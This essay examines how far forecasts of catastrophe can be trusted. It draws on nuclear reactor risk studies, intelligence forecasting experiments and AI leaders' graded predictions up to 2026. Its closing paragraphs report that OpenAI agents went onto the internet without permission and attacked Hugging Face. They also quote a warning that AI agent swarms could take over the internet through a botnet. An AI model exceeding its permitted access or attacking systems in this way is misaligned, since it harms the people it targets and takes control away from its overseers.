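The team got its number by starting with failures, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and working backwards through every combination of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause them. It then combined the failure rates of the parts. This method can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, but the estimate is sensitive to anything that breaks several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If a flood would disable both, and the chance of a flood is one in 1,000, the chance of losing both pumps rises to about one in 900.

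Rasmussen's team thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would change the overall risk much. A review committee later praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disowned the study's summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, explains in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident restored the study's reputation, because the team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both had contributed to the accident.

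Reactors melted down at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986 and at Fukushima, in Japan, in 2011. Whether the estimate was too low, and by how much, depends on what counts as one accident.

| What to count | Core melts | Rate over 15,000 reactor-years | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only accidents from causes the study had modelled | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times as high |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
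| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | About 7 times as high |
| All core damage, under a broader definition | 8 | About 1 in 1,900 | About 11 times as high |

The most favourable count includes only Fukushima because, in the view of Benjamin and colleagues, it was the only accident that came from a risk the study had covered. They say Three Mile Island progressed to a meltdown mainly because operators lacked adequate instruments, which the study hadn't included, and the Chernobyl operators made the kind of mistakes that analysts didn't model. That is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but people who live near a reactor need to know the total risk, including whatever the analysts left out. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate.

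Other points in the study's favor are fairer. Rasmussen's team covered only American water-cooled reactors and warned against applying their figure to later designs, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different type. They also gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty factor of five either way. That would raise the upper bound from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000, so the range would include the rate of 1 in 5,000 implied by the usual count of three melts in 15,000 reactor-years. Three is also a small count, and if the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the expected number of melts would have been 0.75, with about a 4% chance of three or more.

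Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, give the same warning about small numbers. To get more data, they used a list of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. They found that the industry's models underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. The models generally treated each reactor as a closed system in an ideal setting, so they left out cases where one event, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, damages several reactors. After Chernobyl, the industry cut the rate of incidents by about 70%, but the proportion that became very large didn't change noticeably.

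Most independent statisticians side with the critics. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies of the historical record have "almost universally" found that the industry's method greatly understates the risk. Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) concludes that the record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence. Exactly how much the method understates the risk will stay in dispute because there is no authoritative public record of accidents and people disagree about what counts as one, as *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) points out.

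*WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the official number of the study it examined, used experience from American, foreign and navy reactors to conclude that the study's core-melt estimate could not be too low. The Chernobyl meltdown five years later cast doubt on this early reassurance.

### Why AI leaders' numbers are high

NASA's managers underestimated the danger by a factor of more than a thousand, and Rasmussen's team by a factor of about four, by the usual count. AI leaders volunteer high estimates, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

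Feynman suspected that NASA's managers put the chance of a shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000 to keep their funding, although he also thought they might have sincerely believed it because they hardly talked to their engineers. AI companies don't need a low estimate of extinction risk to get permission to release a model, and critics think a high one may attract investors. If a government refused to license any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, companies would probably start producing estimates just below that limit.

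The numbers also refer to different machines. NASA's managers were rating a vehicle that was about to fly, while Hubinger's 10% is mainly about future systems that nobody has built. The closest match to NASA's 1 in 100,000 is therefore a company's assurance that the model it is about to release is safe. The Shuttle and reactor records give outsiders a reason to put the risk higher than such an assurance implies, although METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating for its July 2026 models.

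How people arrive at the number also matters. A reactor analyst adds up the probabilities of the failures on a list, so the total is usually too low if the list is missing anything. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, describe a similar problem: new rockets fail much more often on early flights than models of this kind predict, because the models usually describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already fixed. Amodei didn't get his 25% by adding up a list, and he may already have made a generous allowance for unknown dangers. Multiplying his figure by the reactor study's factor of four would make disaster certain.

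AI leaders may also give high numbers because the danger is high. Hubinger does technical work, as did the engineers whose estimates for the Shuttle turned out to be roughly right. But at NASA the engineers gave higher numbers than their managers, and that pattern doesn't hold across AI companies. Amodei runs an AI company and gives a higher figure than Hubinger, though for a broader event. The Shuttle engineers were also closer to the truth because they took account of how often rockets fail, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

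*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares *Challenger* with AI and argues that the difference in evidence is only one of degree. No one had run large statistical trials of the Shuttle either, and people who manage risks often have to get rough probabilities from experts' judgement. This is a good reason not to ignore AI warnings until there are statistics, but the difference is very large. The Shuttle's engineers had data from 2,900 earlier rocket flights and 250,000 seconds of engine tests. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, and knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt. Konopinski's group had well-tested physics, which let them compare energy gained with energy lost.

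Compton's supposed three in a million and the managers' 1 in 100,000 had no such basis, which makes them more like AI leaders' numbers than the engineers' estimates are. Both figures were far more precise than Compton's or the managers' knowledge justified. A forecaster can't infer from this that AI leaders' numbers are wrong in the same direction, because an unsupported number can be too high as easily as too low.

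Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method for predicting catastrophes on smaller and more common accidents. Sornette and colleagues could do that for reactors because small and large accidents followed the same statistical pattern. AI companies have begun to disclose minor incidents, but nobody has shown that these incidents follow the same pattern as catastrophes would.

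## Whether secret information makes forecasts more accurate

Hubinger has seen unreleased models and internal test results that outside forecasters haven't. It seems obvious that this should improve his forecasts, but researchers have rarely been able to check because people with secret information seldom publish probabilities. The closest thing to an experiment was in 2013 and 2014, when US intelligence analysts with classified information and volunteers without it forecast many of the same events.

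### The classified market and the volunteers

The analysts used a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the intelligence agencies launched the market on their classified network in 2010. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. By the time funding ran out in 2020, about 4,300 people had made some 190,000 forecasts.

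The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran. The project took part in a public tournament that IARPA, the agencies' research arm, held from 2011 to 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives examples of the questions, including one about the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and one about whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away. Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%.

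Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions in an unpublished 2015 paper. The classified market had an average error of about 0.23, while the best method of pooling the volunteers' forecasts had about 0.15, roughly 35% less. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 87% sure of the answer scores about 0.23, and one who is always 92% sure scores about 0.15:

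2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23

2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15

Most people know a simpler version of this result. In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in *The Washington Post* that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepted messages. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, say they don't know what data Ignatius had seen, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and would have good reason to defend the claim, but they acknowledge that nobody compared superforecasters alone with the classified market. The winning method pooled superforecasters' forecasts with those of ordinary volunteers.

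The claim is also misleading because the two groups combined their forecasts in different ways. The volunteers' best method gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the result towards 0 or 100%. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence, because if several forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, those reasons together justify a higher probability. For example, squaring the odds of seven to three turns 70% into about 84%.

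A prediction market needs a lot of trading to be accurate, because the price on a question that few people are watching can stay out of date after important news. A classified market can admit only people with clearance, which limits the number of traders. The table shows how the combinations compared, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb.

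| Forecasters | Classified information | How they combined forecasts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Yes | Prediction market | 0.23 |
| Volunteers | No | Prediction market | About the same |
| Volunteers | No | Plain average | Notably worse |
| Volunteers | No | Best weighted pool | 0.15 |

The fairest comparison is between the two markets, where access to classified information gave the analysts no clear advantage. Nobody combined the analysts' forecasts using the volunteers' best method, so we don't know how much of the 35% gap would have remained. The Good Judgment Project also beat four rival teams in the public tournament by 35–72%, and those teams had no classified information either. Differences in recruits and methods can evidently produce a gap this large without any difference in access to classified information.

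Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, which can make a method look better than it is. That probably didn't matter much here, because several other ways of pooling the volunteers' forecasts came within 2% of it.

The analysts may have had an advantage that the market's forecasts didn't reflect. They chose which questions to answer, and a commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics might have been guessing the price of the rouble. The analysts earned points, while the volunteers received $150 gift cards for a year's work. Experiments suggest that people give secret information too much weight because it is secret, so some analysts may have had useful evidence and overreacted to it.

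How much a secret improves a forecast depends heavily on the question. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy knew that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and outsiders could not have matched his certainty however well they combined their forecasts. But internal test results are only clues to whether AI will kill everyone by 2036, just as intercepted messages are only clues to whether two navies will clash next spring.

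David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, found some evidence that reading restricted intelligence reports improves people's forecasts. He reanalysed an experiment in which five experienced analysts forecast events before and after reading reports about them (*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, Mandel, 2019). Their average error fell from 0.194 to 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.188 for the intelligence community's classified prediction market. When the same analysts estimated the probability that each report implied, the error was 0.252. They apparently learned more from the evidence in the reports than from the reports' own forecasts.

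But the improvement was uneven. By the original experiment's count, reading a report made 113 forecasts more accurate and 91 less accurate, a split that could easily be due to chance. All five analysts already had security clearance and professional experience, so the experiment couldn't measure how the same reports would have affected an outsider's forecasts.

### Officials who were too sure

Secret information won't help much if the people who have it are bad at judging how sure to be. Friedman tested this skill in 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Between 2015 and 2023, they made 63,130 judgements, each giving the chance that a statement was true.

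Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average official had a Brier score of 0.280 on the scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The table compares the officials with the Good Judgment volunteers, who answered different questions, and with members of the public who were paid to take one of the same surveys online.

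| Stated probability | How often true: officials | How often true: volunteers | How often true: paid public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were considering. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% in 244 of them.

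Randomly selected officials spent about two minutes before the survey reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't been told this, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They would still have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

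None of the questions Friedman describes required secret knowledge. Most were about public facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and participants were told not to look up the answers. The officials were even more overconfident on the roughly 2,500 judgements that were forecasts of public events, such as a ceasefire in Ukraine. The study shows how officials judge uncertainty when they answer quickly, but it can't show what a classified briefing would have added.

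Friedman advises readers to treat other people's 10% as closer to 40%. That may be sensible for a survey in which a good share of the statements are true, but it would be a poor adjustment to Hubinger's estimate of extinction. An overconfident person should move their estimates towards the rate at which similar statements turn out to be true, and nobody knows that rate for claims that a new technology will kill everyone. People also tend to believe the statement in front of them, which would push their estimates of extinction up. A forecaster who knows about both biases still can't tell whether 10% is too low or too high.

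### Knowing a subject better than anyone

Tetlock's earlier research tested whether deeper knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. From 1987 to 2003 he collected forecasts from political experts and compared them with what happened. Many did worse than chance, as Kokotajlo reports, and simple statistical rules beat all of them. The experts were also no more accurate on their own specialities than experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes".

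The dilettantes had doctorates too, although the word "dilettantes" has led people to think that amateurs matched the specialists. A group of undergraduates did far worse than either. Knowledge evidently helped up to a point, after which more of it added little. An outside forecaster who has read widely about AI may be in a similar position to the dilettantes, while someone who has only seen Hubinger's post is closer to the undergraduates.

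In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. Hedgehogs were less accurate than foxes, but they are easier to interview because they rely on one idea.

This is only a weak reason to discount Amodei's or Altman's estimates, because they are famous for running large companies, not for their forecasts. It matters more for deciding which employees to listen to. Journalists have more use for Hubinger's "more than 10%" than for Jason Wolfe's admission that he didn't know his own probability, so the public hears more from people who are willing to give a number.

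People can be badly wrong even about projects they run themselves. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that the leaders of medical trials put the chance of finishing on time at 72% on average, but only 13% finished on time. Their average error was 0.52. Someone who knew nothing about the individual trials and predicted the usual rate of on-time completion for each one would have had an average error of 0.14.

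The trial leaders did have useful knowledge. When one trial achieved its main scientific goal and another didn't, the successful trial's leader had given the higher probability 77% of the time. Friedman found the same combination in security officials, who could tell which statements were more likely to be true but were much too certain about them. In both studies, people were better at ranking cases by likelihood than at giving accurate probabilities. An AI insider may likewise be good at judging which of two models is more dangerous. But extinction is a single case with nothing to rank it against, so a forecast of it depends entirely on getting the probability right.

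Intelligence analysts have done much better in their regular work. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat. The analysts were well calibrated and erred mostly by being too cautious. According to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while giving the same probability every time would have explained none of it.

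Access to secrets may have contributed to that success, but no outsiders answered the same questions for comparison. The mix of questions also matters, because an analyst can be right nearly every time about whether a secure government will survive the next six months. Accountability may also explain the success, since managers review analysts' forecasts before the government reads them, and a bad mistake can damage a career. Mandel notes that the analysts were more underconfident on the most important questions, where the pressure was presumably greatest.

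The Canadian analysts' forecasts therefore need the opposite correction from those in Friedman's survey. If an analyst says 80% and such events happen 90% of the time, a reader should move the number away from 50%. Hubinger's post doesn't closely resemble either kind of forecast. He had thought about the subject for years, unlike an official answering a quick survey. But he was replying to a colleague on social media, and nobody will be able to score his answer soon.

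### A panel whose ten years are up

Most forecasts of catastrophe have deadlines decades away, but the deadlines for a few have passed. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists and received 85 replies. He asked for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that the 79 answers to this question had an average of 29.2% and a median of 20%.

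The panel included James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and Siegfried Hecker, who had run Los Alamos. Lugar left out officials then serving in the administration, so much of the panel's secret knowledge was probably out of date. Many members had also spent their careers trying to stop the spread of such weapons. Nearly four-fifths of those who answered thought their country spent too little on that work, and none thought it spent too much.

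There was no nuclear attack, but as with the Cuban missile crisis, one peaceful outcome is weak evidence. A sceptic who had put the chance of an attack at 1% would have given peace a 99% chance, compared with 70.8% under the panel's average, so the result favours the sceptic's estimate by a factor of only 1.4. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should now be about 58% sure of the sceptic's.

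Lugar's other questions make the test somewhat stronger. On average the panel also gave a 32.6% chance of a major biological attack by terrorists within ten years, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a radioactive "dirty bomb" that affected a large part of a city. None of these attacks had happened by 2024, according to Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. If the four risks were independent, the panel's chance of getting through the decade without any of them was

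0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 20%

A sceptic who had said 1% for each risk would have given a 96% chance of no attack, and the outcome would favour the sceptic by nearly five to one. But Lugar pointed out that the risks weren't independent, because a group capable of one kind of attack might attempt another. He put the combined risk over ten years at as much as 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack and reduces the ratio to about three to one. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out how he had arrived at 70%.

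Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it took its numbers at face value. A December 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk made a different mistake, suggesting that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The highest average five-year estimate was 27%, for a dirty bomb, so the panel thought each kind of attack would probably not happen.

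The decade did refute the four members of Lugar's panel who had put the chance of a nuclear attack at 100%. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the following year at 20%, which Arms Control Wonk (2007) calculated would compound to nearly 90% over ten years. At that rate, a decade without an explosion had a chance of about 11%, compared with 99% for a sceptic who gave an explosion a 1% chance over the whole decade. The quiet years up to 2017 therefore favour the sceptic by about nine to one. But Garwin had added that the yearly figure "could be 10 percent", and against that estimate the same years favour the sceptic by less than three to one.

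## How AI insiders' checkable forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI's capabilities, revenue and adoption can be checked within a few years, so they offer a way to test whether insiders understand their own technology better than outsiders do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of such forecasts with what happened.

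Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, also used a survey of AI researchers, his own earlier predictions and AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. He seems to have judged company leaders by their public remarks.

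Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, though Todd thought only by a little. Someone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". This standard is generous, since it allows a promise to take up to three times as long as stated.

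| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
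| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

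The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for fifteen years. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this. Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

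Todd's explanation of his own mistakes makes the leaders' success look less dependent on secrets. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, even though the score had doubled. If that rise took six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Anyone could have done either calculation from published scores. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

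Amodei has described his own method in much the same way. In March 2025 he said the "exponential trends" behind his earlier predictions would lead to models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He and his colleagues had measured those trends around 2019, on models that cost as little as $1,000 to train, and he recalled predicting then that AI would earn billions within five years. Working inside a lab probably helped him notice the trends early. By 2025 they were public, and the outsiders' main mistake was not believing they would continue.

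The six results in the table aren't independent tests either. If models improve faster than expected, their scores, revenue and use at work will probably all beat the forecasts. Someone who always expects rapid progress will look skilled in any period when progress is rapid.

### What named leaders predicted

The clearest miss was Elon Musk's late-2024 prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Eight months after that deadline, OpenAI was celebrating a system that could do an intern's research under human direction.

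Amodei's best-known forecast is harder to grade. At the same event in March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by 10 September at the latest, but he didn't say whose code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a list that grades forecasts from that year, thought Amodei was "probably wrong" but wouldn't have been surprised if the true share was high. The forecast was almost certainly wrong if he meant all code written worldwide, but it may have been much closer for code at Anthropic, which outsiders had no good way to check.

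He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. The word "may" makes that forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether it was secure.

Altman hedged in the same way in January 2025, writing that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger counts this forecast as a miss too. The first half is debatable, since companies were using agents by then, but Todd found no large effect on employment or the wider economy even by October 2026.

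In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had been met. Its definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so a system that finished a three-day task one time in five might qualify.

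The Engadget headline *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) attributed the claim to the company, while the Help Net Security headline *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) presented it as fact. Still, OpenAI had named the date a year ahead, and meeting an ambitious research deadline to the month is unusual.

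| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Clear miss |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mostly a miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of "the code" | September 2025 | Miss for code in general; unclear for Anthropic's |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of it | March 2026 | Too hedged to score |
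| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

This looks worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders. The results in AI Forecast Ledger are worse still. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one was right, which predicted a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and grades them only as right or wrong.

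Grading that way can hide who was closer. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The solution came about nine months after McLau's deadline. The median researcher's forecast in the December 2024 survey was 28 years too late, but nobody could have marked it wrong until AI solved a problem. A prediction that something will take decades can go unchallenged for most of that time, long after the deadline for a short-term prediction has passed.

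The AI 2027 scenario, co-written by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, turned out similarly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on their numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75%. At those rates, something they expected in 12 months would take 16 to 18 months. Their forecasts were too early, but most outsiders' forecasts were too late by a larger margin.

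### Who was right in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more systematic test, because participants in its 2022 tournament gave probabilities on the same questions before anyone knew the answers. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities with the actual AI results.

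| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so. On each result the experts had given two to four times the probability. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one:

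(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

They aren't independent, since the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they count as a single test, the ratio is closer to three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier experiment, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023.

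When the institute counted every subject, the experts lost their advantage and were about as accurate as the superforecasters. This was partly because both groups expected too much from climate technology, and the experts expected more. By 2024, machines were removing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had also predicted cheaper green hydrogen than the superforecasters had, and it turned out more expensive than either group predicted.

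Specialists may simply expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be right. A rule that extended current trends did better than the individual forecasters on the 38 questions, and so did a rule that assumed no change, although many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters had given higher or lower estimates of extinction, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants therefore offers little guidance on whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

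That result is weaker than it sounds. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so someone who foresaw AI's progress but misjudged carbon capture could get a mediocre score. The AI experts as a group did better on the AI questions and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. But with only two groups, who also differed in their jobs and social circles, we can't tell whether accuracy on the AI questions was related to the extinction estimates.

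### From capability to catastrophe

If superforecasters gave extinction a low probability partly because they expected AI to develop slowly, they should raise that probability now. When the tournament's organisers asked them to assume that AI with human-level abilities would arrive by 2070, their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%. They might go higher if told to assume 2030, since people would have less time to prepare. Even so, most of their disagreement with Hubinger was apparently not about how fast AI would develop.

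One participant recalled that many superforecasters had taken recent AI progress for the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Someone who dismissed reports of rapid progress for that reason may have dismissed warnings of danger for the same reason, without examining either closely. Because these superforecasters were wrong about progress, we should be less confident in their judgment of the danger, although we can't infer the right probability of catastrophe from their error.

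Insiders, however, have made some of their worst errors about AI's effects. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by 2026, even though they badly underestimated what the models would be able to do. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger lists among insiders' misses Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, made when he worked at Google, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Altman's forecast about companies' output also failed. In both cases the technology improved, but institutions changed more slowly than the insider had assumed.

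Extinction would be this kind of effect, since it depends partly on how institutions respond. Large effects can also start late and then grow quickly, so two years of little change in the economic statistics offers limited reassurance.

Loss of control depends on how models behave as well as how capable they are, and Amodei has said that trends are a poor guide to behaviour. At the event where he predicted Nobel-level intelligence within a few years, he also said that "what they can do is unpredictable" and that developers don't truly know a model's abilities until a million people have used it. He was confident about models' general ability but unsure about any particular dangerous act, and a forecast of catastrophe has to cover both.

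The insiders' record gives outside forecasters good reason to move their own dates for powerful AI closer to the insiders', while allowing for delays like those Todd found. It gives them much less reason to adopt the insiders' probabilities for what happens after it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it an open problem whether methods based on short-run track records can work for long-range questions.

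### Forecasts still open

Several predictions about powerful AI come due soon, but Anthropic's leaders have given more than one date. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". In March, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected systems with Nobel-level intellectual abilities in late 2026 or early 2027. Also in March, at the event where he made his forecast about code, Amodei said with 70 or 80% confidence that such models were two, three or "maybe four years" away, which extends the deadline to March 2029. Arrival in 2028 would fit the last forecast but not the first two, so he and his critics could still disagree about whether he was right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of the company's date and tries to specify what would have to be true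 for it to be right.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Musk has said that AI will "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, so a single miss would prove his stated probability wrong.

Amodei's warning about the internet is different because it concerns danger as well as ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his prediction that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

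The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so the period runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, accurately reported that a takeover could come "as soon as six months from now". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, wrote "within half a year", which misstates the earliest date as the latest.

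Amodei's warning was conditional. It was about a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet without permission in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, he also thought the danger would arise unless companies spent more time putting safeguards in place.

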